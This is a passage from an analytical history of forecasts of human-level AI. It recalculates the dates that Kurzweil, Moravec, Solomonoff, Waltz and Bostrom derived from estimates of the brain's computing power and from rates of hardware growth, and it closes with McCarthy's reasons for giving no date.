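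The book's other dates imply that the computing power $1,000 buys would double faster before 2020 than after it. Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray* lists the book's predictions for 2009, which include a $1,000 computer that performs about a trillion calculations per second. Reaching 20 million billion by 2020 requires a 20,000-fold gain in 11 years, or one doubling about every nine months. The Independent reports that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a small village's brains by 2030 and of the whole US population's by 2048. For a population of about 270 million, that is 28 doublings in the 28 years after 2020, or one per year. If computing power had also doubled yearly from 2009, the predicted date for one brain would have been 2023.

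The book also put the brain's memory at a million billion bits, about ten for each synapse. The Independent's columnist priced that much memory at about $200 million and reported that Kurzweil expected the price to fall to $1,000. If Kurzweil meant this for 2020 too, the price had to halve roughly every 14 months. If it halved every 18 months, it would reach $1,000 in 2025.

The columnist added his own estimate that a supercomputer might rival the brain as early as 2010, because supercomputers are often ten years ahead of desktop machines. Other figures in his column imply a date of 2013. He put the speed of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue at about 10 trillion calculations per second, or 1/2,000 of the brain figure. Closing that gap takes 11 doublings. At the rate he quoted, one doubling every 18 months, that would take until 2013, counting from Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world champion,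 Garry Kasparov.

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI was later than his date for the hardware. According to a publisher's note, he predicted in his 1999 and 2005 books that computers would have human-level intelligence by 2029. AI Impacts reports that in the 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he also argued that a technological singularity would occur around 2045. In a talk published by Edge as *The Singularity*, he said many observers accepted that the hardware would arrive in about twenty years, but that it was more controversial whether the software would be ready.

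| Forecast made | What Kurzweil expected | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | A personal neural computer as fast as the brain | 2012 |
| 1992 | The same for memory | 2019 |
| 1999 | A $1,000 PC at about a trillion calculations per second | 2009 |
| 1999 | A $1,000 PC as fast as the brain | 2020 |
| 1999 and 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| 2005 | A technological singularity | Around 2045 |

Kurzweil had done well with chess. The Independent notes that in 1988 he predicted a computer would beat a grandmaster in 1998, a year after Deep Blue's victory. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig got the year right in their 1995 textbook. They plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and, as *Forecasting AI Progress* recounts, extrapolated to 1997. But chess programs and human players are rated on the same scale, so they could extend a record of actual play to a known target, whereas the target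 in the connection-counting method is itself an estimate.

### Which figures were measured and which were guessed

Computer speed was the most reliable input, since engineers can measure how many connections a machine processes per second. Neuron counts also came from measurement, but they were rough. Skeptic reports that the usual estimate rose from between 3 and 10 billion to 100 billion in thirty years. Two years after Kurzweil used 100 billion, The New York Times' *Making Electronics Mimic Biology* (1994) put the number at three billion. That difference equals about five doublings of computer speed, which would shift a predicted date by about seven and a half years if speed doubles every 18 months.

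Estimates of the connections per neuron varied as much. Scott Fahlman, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Popular Science that neurobiologists could give him "one thousand or ten thousand" per neuron. A course slide from MIT's *6.034 Artificial Intelligence* (2004) gives 10 billion to a trillion neurons, with 1,000 to 100,000 connections each. Multiplying the low figures and then the high ones gives totals from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> connections, a difference that would take 20 years to cover if computing power doubled every 18 months. Kurzweil's total of 100 trillion was still close to the more recent figure of 150 trillion, and correcting it would delay his date by less than a year.

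His 200 signals per second was closer to a guess, and the essay gives no source for it. Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, put the maximum at about 100 per second because of how long a nerve pulse lasts. MIT's slide gives a neuron's switching time as a thousandth of a second, which would allow up to 1,000. These are upper limits, but the calculation requires an average. Furber (2004), in *A real-time simulation of the human brain*, used a few tens per second, while Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent not* assumed one per second. With a doubling time of 18 months, using 200 instead of one makes the estimated date more than 11 years later.

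| Source | Neurons | Connections per neuron | Signals per second | Calculations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1992 | 10<sup>11</sup> | 1,000 | 200 | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| *Brain on the Back of an Envelope* | 10<sup>10</sup> | 1,000 | 100 | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Cochrane and colleagues (product worked out from their figures) | 10<sup>11</sup> | 1,000 | 100 | 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Furber | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10,000 | A few tens | About 10<sup>16</sup> |
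| Scientific American | 10<sup>11</sup> | Up to 100,000 | 1 | At least 10<sup>15</sup> |

The five totals are within a factor of 20 of one another, which makes the method look more reliable than it is. Furber's total is close to Kurzweil's because he assumed ten times as many connections but a much lower rate, and the two differences largely offset each other. All five totals also rest on the assumption that one signal crossing one synapse is equivalent to one calculation.

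Nobody had measured how much computing the brain does. Fahlman said neurobiologists could not tell him exactly what goes on in the synapse. Scientific American objected that the brain may also process information at levels above and below neurons and synapses, and that scientists do not know how it encodes information. Stuart Hameroff, a researcher at the University of Arizona, held an extreme version of this view, according to The New York Times. He argued that protein cylinders inside each neuron are themselves computing systems. If he were right, an estimate based on neurons and synapses would be far too low. Such an estimate could also be too high, since a computer may not need to reproduce every signal to do the same job. Moravec started from what the retina accomplishes and got a figure 200 times lower than Kurzweil's. A later Open Philanthropy study compared four methods.

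The brain's memory capacity is just as hard to estimate. Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, accepted that the brain has about a hundred trillion synapses but doubted that people remember nearly that much. He cited Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, who had reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music and later took memory tests. None of them retained more than about two bits per second for long. At that rate, learning for twelve hours a day over 100 years would give about three billion bits, which would already have fit on a compact disc in 1994. Kurzweil's figure of a million billion bits is more than 300,000 times larger. If computer memory doubles every 18 months, it takes 27 years to grow that much, the full length of his 1992 memory forecast.

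Landauer's figure covers only what people could later reproduce in a test. Minsky noted that nobody had a well-founded estimate for skills such as painting or skiing, though he saw no reason why they should need more memory. A machine that copied the brain's wiring might still have to store every synapse.

To estimate how fast computers would improve, forecasters had records of past prices and speeds, but they had to assume that the trend would continue and choose which period to measure it over. In the late 1990s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom reported in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that the doubling time for processor speed had once been two years, had since fallen to 18 months, and might be as short as 12 months on the latest data.

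### How errors change the date

A tenfold error in the brain figure equals 3.3 doublings. If the figure is ten times too low, the forecast date is five years too early at an 18-month doubling time, two and a half years too early at nine months, and more than six and a half years too early at 24 months. If the figure is ten times too high, the date is too late by the same amount. The effect is the same whichever factor is wrong, whether it is the number of neurons or the signals per second.

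The table applies this to Kurzweil's 1992 calculation. It keeps the Ricoh machine as the starting point and varies the other two inputs.

| Doubling time | Brain figure ten times lower (2 × 10<sup>15</sup>) | Kurzweil's figure (2 × 10<sup>16</sup>) | Brain figure ten times higher (2 × 10<sup>17</sup>) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2010 | 2012 | 2015 |
| 12 months | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
| 18 months | 2028 | 2033 | 2038 |
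| 24 months | 2040 | 2046 | 2053 |

Across any row, a hundredfold change in the brain figure moves the date by five to 13 years. Lengthening the doubling time from nine months to 24 moves it by 34 years in the middle column. Kurzweil spent more of his essay on the brain than on the growth rate, but his answer depended more on the growth rate.

The predicted date depends on the starting machine as well as the brain figure. If Kurzweil had started with an ordinary PC, which was a thousand times slower than the neural computer, he would have needed ten more doublings. With an 18-month doubling time, that would have put parity in 2048.

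### The 1994 estimate of 21 years

The source of a 1994 estimate that human-level AI was 21 years away, or due in 2015, remains unidentified. Other forecasts from the period looked about as far ahead. In 1992 Kurzweil expected computers to match the brain's speed in 20 years. In September 1994 The New York Times reviewed David Freedman's book *Brainmakers*, in which an optimistic neural-network researcher said that "a silicon brain" was about 25 years away, or around 2019. The reviewer found this eerie because the field's founders had originally expected to need about as long. Cochrane's forecast, which Connor reported in May 1995, was also for 2015.

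If the estimate came from counting connections, running the formula backwards gives the gap its author must have assumed. The last column of the table shows how fast the starting machine would have been if the author had also used Kurzweil's brain figure.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 21 years | Gap in 1994 | Starting machine, in calculations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 28 | About 268 million | 75 million |
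| 12 months | 21 | About 2.1 million | 9.5 billion |
| 18 months | 14 | 16,384 | 1.2 trillion |
| 24 months | 10.5 | About 1,450 | 14 trillion |

The 24-month row is hard to believe with this brain figure, because it requires a 1994 machine faster than The Independent's figure for Deep Blue three years later. The nine-month row fits Kurzweil's approach, since 75 million calculations per second is not far below the RN100's 128 million.

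A smaller estimate of the brain's computing power allows other routes to 2015. Dividing Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS by the 2.1 million-fold growth over 21 years in the 12-month row gives a starting machine of 48 MIPS. Personal computers passed that speed between 1993 and 1997, by his figures. He allowed one byte of memory per synapse, or 100 million megabytes for the whole brain, and the same division gives 48 megabytes. Someone in 1994 could therefore have reached 2015 by starting with a specialised neural computer and Kurzweil's nine-month doubling, or with a fast desktop machine, annual doubling and a brain figure 200 times smaller.

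With an 18-month doubling time, a tenfold error in the estimate for the brain would move the forecast date from 2015 to 2010 or 2020. Allowing "about 21 years" a margin of a quarter of its length gives the same range, so a larger error could make the forecast miss even if computers improved exactly as its author expected.

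## Dates from comparing the retina with computer vision

Forecasters who counted connections had to assume that one signal crossing one synapse equals one calculation. Hans Moravec avoided that assumption by looking for a part of the brain whose job computers could already do. He counted the instructions a computer needed for that job and scaled the result up to the whole brain. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and he wrote programs that did similar work for robots.

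### The calculation of 1998

The retina has about 100 million neurons of five kinds, which process the image before it leaves the eye. The last of them, the ganglion cells, send about a million fibres to the brain through the optic nerve. Each fibre signals a difference in brightness in one small patch of the image, either across space (an edge) or over time (a movement). Robot vision programs extract the same information from camera images.

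Moravec went from the retina to the brain in four steps:

1. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
2. The retina makes about a million detections per image, which would take a computer 100 million instructions.
3. It processes about ten images a second, which brings the total to a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it needs about 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second.

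This is 1,000 instructions per second for each of 100 billion neurons. Moravec accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His estimate was for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

Personal computers ran at a little over 100 MIPS in 1997, so they fell short by a factor of a million, or 20 doublings. Moravec put the doubling time at two years until the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s, and about 12 months after that. The gap would close in 2017 with annual doubling and in 2027 with doubling every 18 months. His date of the 2020s for $1,000 machines requires a doubling time of roughly 14 to 19 months.

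The forecast therefore depended on up to three more decades of rapid growth. In 1996, scientific magazines and newspapers warned that progress in electronics might end within a decade, because chip factories were becoming too expensive and transistors too small to work reliably. Moravec replied that engineers had issued similar warnings in the mid-1970s, after which progress sped up. He also pointed to experimental devices, such as single-electron transistors, that work better as they shrink.

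### Checks against chess and memory

Moravec tested his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov. Its special chips processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would, although its general-purpose part managed only 1,000 MIPS. Three million MIPS is about 1/30 of his estimate. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. If so, the two players' similar strength supported the estimate.

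This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain figure were ten times higher, the implied efficiency would be 1/300, which is no easier to rule out. At best the match suggests a lower limit of 3 million MIPS, and only if Deep Blue's method of playing wasted little of its computing power.

The second check used memory. From the first electronic computers to the supercomputers of the 1990s, machines had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed. Moravec allowed one byte per synapse, which gave the brain 100 million megabytes and matched his 100 million MIPS exactly, but the match depends on that assumed byte. He also explained that people configure computers to respond on a human time scale, and that machines built for other purposes have quite different ratios.

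He also applied the conversion to animals. By this measure, a 100-MIPS computer, like the one that steered Carnegie Mellon's experimental vehicle Navlab along roads, matched a housefly, which has 100,000 neurons. Following a road and flying around a room are hard to compare, so this mainly shows that the conversion doesn't give an absurd result for a small brain.

### Whether the retina can represent the brain

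The journal that published Moravec's paper also published an exchange with its critics, *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). In it, Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is highly optimised and has a stereotyped layout, which could bias the estimate. The retina also has to be flat, whereas the cortex seems to be a dense three-dimensional network that could do much more computing in the same space.

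Moravec agreed that the retina was not typical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent. He thought his figure for the brain could be too high, because vision is so important and the retina must be thin and transparent, so it may have evolved to pack in more computing than average brain tissue. The figure could also be too low, since the rest of the brain does not have to be transparent and may have evolved better designs.

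The 1,000 MIPS figure for the retina covers only edge and motion detection, so it is too low if the retina does other useful work. The figure also depends on how efficiently the vision programs are written. In the 1970s Moravec estimated that the same operations would need 10 to 100 times as much computing power in interpreted Lisp, a programming language popular with AI researchers, as in carefully written machine code.

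A third difficulty is that the brain is less efficient at some tasks than at vision. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, argued that evolution had refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, but reasoning for perhaps less than 100,000. He estimated that an average computer was already a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and common sense. On this view, a machine might match people at some kinds of reasoning with much less computing power than the estimate for the whole brain. Human-level AI still needs the full amount if it has to see and move as well as people do, or if its reasoning depends on the machinery for seeing and moving.

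### Scaling by neurons or by volume

Moravec multiplied his figure for the retina by 100,000 to get one for the whole brain, so his estimate depends heavily on what he chose to scale by. Sandberg pointed out that the brain has 100 billion to a trillion neurons, only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by that ratio gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS for the brain. By this calculation, Moravec's 100 million MIPS would be 10 to 100 times too large, although Sandberg wrote that it might be 10 to 100 times too small.

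Moravec defended comparing the retina and the brain by volume rather than by number of neurons. Evolution can produce two small neurons or one twice as large with the same materials and energy, so he expected it to maximise the computing done per unit of volume. A single neuron with ten thousand synapses might do as much computing as 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. Neurons in the brain also tend to be much larger than those in the retina. His estimate by volume works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron in the brain, compared with ten for each neuron in the retina.

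The argument is reasonable, but its factor of 100 between the two kinds of neuron is based on their size, not on measurements of what they compute. The ratio of brain volume to retina volume is also uncertain. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, or at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. The brain is 30,000 times larger than a retina of that size. His ratio of 100,000 would require a retina of about 0.015 cubic centimetres.

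Sandberg also made an estimate from the cortex, assuming it has about 100 million columns, each a group of around 100 neurons that acts as a unit. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10<sup>14</sup> links. At 100 signals per second per link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10 billion MIPS, close to Kurzweil's figure. Moravec replied that counting signals was not a very useful way to measure computation, because the same number of signals can produce very different amounts of useful work.

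The table shows when a personal computer would reach each figure, starting from 100 MIPS in 1997.

| Basis of the estimate | Brain figure | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina scaled to 100 billion neurons | 1 million MIPS | 2010 | 2017 | 2024 |
| Retina scaled to a trillion neurons | 10 million MIPS | 2014 | 2022 | 2030 |
| Retina scaled by volume (Moravec) | 100 million MIPS | 2017 | 2027 | 2037 |
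| Links between cortical columns (Sandberg) | 10 billion MIPS | 2024 | 2037 | 2050 |

With an 18-month doubling time, scaling by volume puts the date ten years later than scaling by 100 billion neurons.

### How the figure grew from the 1970s to the 1990s

Moravec first compared brains with computers as a student at Stanford University's AI laboratory, where he was programming a vehicle to find its way with a television camera. The laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, ran at about 1 MIPS and took several minutes to process each picture. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) estimated in two ways how far computers fell short of the brain.

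One estimate was based on vision. A simple operation such as sharpening the edges in a million-point image would take the PDP-10 160 seconds, or about 160 instructions per point, not far from the 100 he used in 1998. He assumed that the visual part of the brain performs a thousand such operations on each image and handles ten images a second. On those assumptions, the PDP-10 was 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this to about 100,000 because a program doesn't need to apply every operation to every part of the picture.

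The other estimate assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing once a millisecond. This gives 40 trillion bits per second, compared with at most 10 million for the PDP-10 on the same measure. The ratio is 4 million, which Moravec described as about a million. A million 1-MIPS machines together perform 10<sup>12</sup> instructions per second, the figure for the brain that he later remembered using in these years.

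Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) used this gap to estimate a date. For $1,000 a buyer could assemble a microcomputer somewhat less powerful than the PDP-10, so a million of them would cost about $1 billion. Moravec expected computing to become a hundred times cheaper in the next five years and ten times cheaper again in the five after that, which would bring the price of the million machines down to $1 million by 1988. But the price of an electronic switch had been falling only tenfold every five years. At that rate, the same thousandfold drop would have taken until 1993.

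His adviser, John McCarthy, disagreed. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy wrote that current ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times as much processing power. He also thought existing computers could achieve it if someone programmed them well enough. Moravec later called this view plausible for reasoning but "preposterous for sensing" in his 2000 essay *ripples and puddles*. Eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second, enough by itself to overwhelm the computers of the time.

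In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec explained why his dates kept changing. He had imagined a crash programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, costing a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s it was clear that nobody would pay for one. He then expected a sufficiently powerful supercomputer in about 20 years, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. By the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely.

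According to Moravec, the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computing power per dollar rose throughout, but the price of the machines researchers used fell just as fast, from $10 million in the mid-1960s to $10,000 for a workstation in the late 1980s. Moravec therefore began to base his forecasts on computers that a researcher or a household could afford.

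In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec replaced an earlier estimate based on the switching of neurons with one based on the retina. He put the retina at 10<sup>9</sup> operations per second and the brain at 10<sup>13</sup>, equal to ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. If computing power per dollar kept growing a thousandfold every twenty years, a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030.

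In 2004 Moravec recalled that he had scaled up from the retina by neuron count. With the counts he gave in 1998, that method yields a factor of 1,000 and an estimate of only 10<sup>12</sup> for the brain. The factor of 10,000 he used is midway, on a logarithmic scale, between the ratios by neuron count and by volume, but he did not explain it in his account.

The change to volume in the 1990s raised the brain figure to 10<sup>14</sup>. At a two-year doubling time, a tenfold increase would have delayed the $1,000 computer by almost seven years, but new data showed that prices were falling faster than before, which offset the delay. His 2004 account still gives a date of about 2030.

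### The date Moravec gave for human-level AI

The 1978 article treated ability separately from hardware. It predicted that machines able to think as well as people would begin to appear by 1988 if software development kept pace.

The date in *Mind Children* has caused more confusion. According to the wiki page *Hans Moravec*, which reposts a summary from the blog Astral Codex Ten, he predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010. Other readers have taken the book's date to be 2028, or somewhere between 2010 and 2030.

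The year 2010 comes from the forecast about a $10 million supercomputer. In that sentence, Moravec gives the computing power "required for a humanlike computer" but no date for when anyone would have a program to run on it. He had also stopped expecting AI researchers to get such machines. The range of 2010 to 2030 combines his dates for two computers at very different prices, so it is not a forecast of ability either.

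The case for 2028 is stronger. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, summarised *Mind Children* as placing "humanlike performance" in $10,000 personal computers in forty years. The book's own phrase, "human equivalence in 40 years", could refer to hardware, since Moravec had used "human equivalence" that way in 1978. But the book also describes the robots that would work alongside people in half a century, around 2038, which would reason far better than people and perceive and move about as well.

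The 1988 forecast for human-level AI is therefore best scored as "about 2028". A margin of ten years either way, a quarter of the forty-year forecast, gives a range of 2018 to 2038, which also includes the date for the robots.

In 1991 Moravec gave a schedule for four generations of robots. The first, in 2000 to 2010, would have roughly the brainpower of a reptile. The second would learn like small mammals, and the third would imagine its actions in advance, like monkeys. The fourth, in 2030 to 2040, would have human-like reasoning and most human abilities. He did not expect machines that could replace people in every essential task until 2050 or later.

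In his 1998 book, Moravec again put human-like performance forty years away, this time in $1,000 computers. That implies 2038, ten years later than the date he had given a decade before. He expected to revise the date again, and thought his schedule was probably "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

In March 1998, Moravec calculated a much earlier date. Robin Hanson, then a health-policy scholar at Berkeley, had asked whether progress would speed up if a few researchers got supercomputers and the rest lost their jobs. Moravec answered with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers start with 100-MIPS computers, power per dollar doubles every year, and AI with full human performance needs 100 million MIPS. They succeed in year 20, or 2017 if 1998 is year 1. Ten researchers sharing the same budget would have enough power in year 14, but he doubted that so few people could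 do the necessary trial and error. In the model, the software is ready as soon as ordinary workstations are fast enough, so the result illustrates his reasoning and should not replace the book's date of about 2038.

The table gives his main forecasts. The forecasts for 1988 and about 2000, in the last column, depended on conditions that he stated at the time or later.

| Forecast made | Brain figure, operations per second | When the hardware would be available | Human-level ability |
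|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | About 10<sup>12</sup> | 1988, for about $1 million | 1988, if software kept pace |
| End of the 1970s | About 10<sup>12</sup> | About 2000, in a supercomputer | About 2000, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| 1988 | 10<sup>13</sup> | Before 2010 for $10 million, by 2030 for $1,000 | About 2028 |
| 1991 | 10<sup>13</sup> | Before 2041 | 2030 to 2040 for most human abilities |
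| 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> | About 2008 in a supercomputer, in the 2020s for $1,000 | About 2038 |

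## Dates that allow time for the software

Moravec's 1978 date depended on software keeping pace with hardware, and he did not estimate how long the programs would take if software fell behind. Turing's estimate of sixty programmers working for fifty years comes to 3,000 programmer-years, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks calls tiny compared with many modern software systems. But Turing based his estimate on an assumed program length. By the 1980s, some researchers thought the field lacked a theory, and nobody could estimate the work of developing one from an assumed length.

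### Solomonoff's milestones

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic complexity theory, had worked since the 1950s on getting machines to learn general rules from examples. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he divided the route to human-level AI and beyond into seven milestones and estimated the time between them.

Solomonoff took the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 as milestone A. Milestone B is a general theory of problem solving that would explain how a machine can learn from data and from its own experience, invent and test new concepts, and store information in a usable form. He thought this could take 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. He wrote that too few people were working on such theories and that the commercial success of expert systems was drawing bright graduate students away.

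Milestone C is a machine that can usefully work on improving itself. Newell and Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat had not got his program Eurisko to devise good heuristics for itself. Milestone D is a computer that can read almost any English text and add most of the content to its database. Solomonoff thought the computer would have to learn English as a child does, starting with simple sentences, because word meanings vary too much with context for programmers to specify them all. He expected both milestones within five or ten years of the general theory.

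Milestone E, "only a few years more" away, is a machine that solves problems about as well as a person in the fields it was designed for, presumably mathematics, science and industry. This is narrower than human-level AI. Milestone F is a machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community, and milestone G is one with many times that capacity.

The table follows the notes to the online edition of the essay, which take "a few years" to mean ten.

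| Milestone | Interval | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| B: general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985 | 1986 to 2035 |
| C and D: self-improvement and reading English | 5 to 10 years after B | 1991 to 2045 |
| E: human-level ability in specific fields | "A few years" after C and D, taken as ten | 2001 to 2055 |
| F: capacity of the computer science community | About 10 years after E | 2011 to 2065 |
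| G: many times that capacity | About 11 years after F | 2022 to 2076 |

If "a few years" means three, the range for milestone E becomes 1994 to 2048. AI Impacts allows ten or fifteen years for the whole step from B to E, which gives 1996 to 2050. Solomonoff thought the theory would more likely take 2 to 25 years, which narrows the table's range for E to 2002 to 2030.

Solomonoff also thought that Japan's "fifth generation" project, which aimed to put a large number of expert systems into one very fast computer, might produce something superficially like milestone E without a general theory. But expert systems imitate conscious reasoning, and he expected the approach to run into serious limits if the unconscious mind works differently, as many people suspected.

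### What happens once machines do research

Solomonoff used a mathematical model to estimate the time between milestone E and milestone G. He assumed that the price of computing halves every four years and that this rate depends on how many computer scientists are working, so once machines can do computer science, each added machine makes the price fall faster.

In the model, c is the size of the community, counting people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on machines, measured so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price. The equations are:

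dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The community grows by the amount spent times what each dollar buys, and computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Setting A at 0.173 makes the price halve every four years when c is 1, and every two years when c is 2. Combining the equations gives:

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Because c is squared, growth speeds up until c reaches infinity after a finite time, however small the spending. Solomonoff calculated that this takes 4.6 years if R is 1, about 11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Solving the equation for R = 0.1 shows that most of the growth comes near the end. The community doubles after about 5.3 years, reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9.

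Solomonoff wrote that infinite results usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and that the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. He still thought growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years was very likely, and that was his milestone G.

To choose R, he estimated that hardware with the power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, they would cost about $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would make R equal to 0.1, and the process would end in about 2036.

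This calculation conflicts with the early dates in the table. In 2011, ten thousand machines would still have cost about $1.1 billion at Solomonoff's rate. Reaching milestone G by 2022 would therefore have required spending about $110 million a year, not $10 million.

The result also depends on whether twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Solomonoff gave no evidence that they do, and people who work on the same problem often duplicate one another's results. At the same spending, hundredfold growth would take about 16 years if the rate of progress rose only with the square root of the community's size, and about 30 years if extra researchers made no difference.

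In an afterthought, Solomonoff wrote that his $10 million might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10, which would delay the hardware by 6 to 13 years. But he thought he had overestimated the size of machine needed to match the community by at least as much, probably much more. Scientists share their ideas slowly, through speech and writing, while the parts of one large machine could exchange everything they had worked out.

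### Waltz's hardware date and the years of learning

Three years later, in *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines*, David Waltz (1988) gave a firm date for the hardware but declined to give one for the software. He worked on programs for the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 processors that cost about $4 million. Five of them would cost $20 million, the price of the most expensive supercomputer of the day. Using Jacob Schwartz's estimate of the brain's power, Waltz calculated that the five together would fall short of the brain by a factor of four million.

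DARPA, the US defence research agency, was aiming for a thousandfold increase in computing power over ten years. At that pace the gap would close in about 22 years, and Waltz allowed until 2012. Memory would take longer. The brain held 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> bytes by Schwartz's figures, and that much memory would have cost $20 trillion, about ten times the US national debt by Waltz's reckoning. The price of memory had fallen tenfold every five years for 35 years, so a millionfold drop to $20 million would take another 30 years, until 2017.

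The memory date depends heavily on Schwartz's figure. With Moravec's allowance of one byte per synapse, or 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, the same calculation gives 2004. In the same issue of the journal *Daedalus*, Daniel Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine, wrote that nobody knew, even to within a factor of 100, how much acquired information the brain holds. An error of that size shifts the date by ten years at Waltz's rate of price decline.

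Waltz expected hardware to be the easiest part. He wrote that there was no suitable science of cognition and the mechanisms of perception, memory, reasoning and attention were still mysterious. He saw no way to extend heuristic search, the basis of nearly all AI until then, to human-like intelligence. He also expected a truly intelligent program to be too large to write by hand. He thought programming teams worked best with about five people and that adding more would not speed up the work. The machine would therefore have to learn much of its own structure.

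Two-month-old infants already show surprise when one object seems to pass through another, before they could have learned about solid objects by touch. Waltz concluded that engineers would have to build some of this innate organisation into a machine, but nobody knew what it was. He expected the work on theory, knowledge and software to continue "well beyond 2017".

Waltz thought the machine might then need as long as the twenty years people take to reach adult competence, and that researchers would probably have to run such an experiment more than once. AI Impacts summarizes his forecast as hardware in 2017 and perhaps another twenty years for human-level AI, which suggests 2037. But in the essay, the twenty years begin only when both the hardware and its initial structure are ready. If both were ready in 2017, one twenty-year attempt would end in 2037 and a second, started after the first,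 in 2057. Each year of delay in working out the structure would push both dates back by a year.

### Bostrom's case for the first third of the century

Nick Bostrom thought brain research could supply the software at about the time the hardware arrived. His 1998 paper was about superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He expected it to follow human-level AI soon, because machines could run on faster hardware every year and copy skills from one another without repeating the training.

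Bostrom used two estimates of the brain's processing power. The lower was Moravec's 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. For the upper one, he multiplied 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and five bits per signal, which gives 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>, and he rounded this to 10<sup>17</sup>. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second. Assuming that speeds would double every 12 to 18 months, he estimated that supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. The dates for the upper figure match the unrounded 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

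These dates were for the world's best supercomputers, which AI researchers would not necessarily get to use. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years for them to get access to such machines, so leading AI laboratories might have had to wait until 2034 in the slowest case. He also warned that Moore's law probably had little predictive power more than fifteen years ahead, and both dates for his upper figure lie beyond that limit.

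For the software, Bostrom proposed finding out how the brain learns and how it is organised at birth, then building a network that works on the same principles and raising it like a child, with cameras, microphones and robot limbs. The plan would fail if each mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit, but he argued that the cortex is more flexible than that. In newborn ferrets, researchers replaced the normal input to the brain's hearing area with signals from the eyes, and the area became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. Bostrom thought the brain might have as few as two or three learning rules.

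He estimated that learning enough about the brain would take fifteen years, until 2012, and called this "a wild guess". He took it seriously mainly because computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier and researchers were getting better instruments. The ferret experiments support his claim that there may be fairly little to discover, but they don't show how long discovering it will take.

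Bostrom also argued that the failures of the 1970s and 1980s should not count against his prediction, because computers then had roughly the power of an insect's brain. In 2005 he added that IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had passed Moravec's figure, and that there had apparently been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

Bostrom opened the paper by promising "the case for" superhuman AI within the first third of the century (by about 2033), which readers could take as a forecast that it would probably happen. In 2008 he explained that he had meant only to set out the arguments on one side. He put the overall chance of superhuman AI by that date below 50%.

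### McCarthy's reasons for giving no date

In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), John McCarthy rejected this whole method of prediction. He wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He added that most AI researchers believed the field needed fundamentally new ideas, and so nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive.

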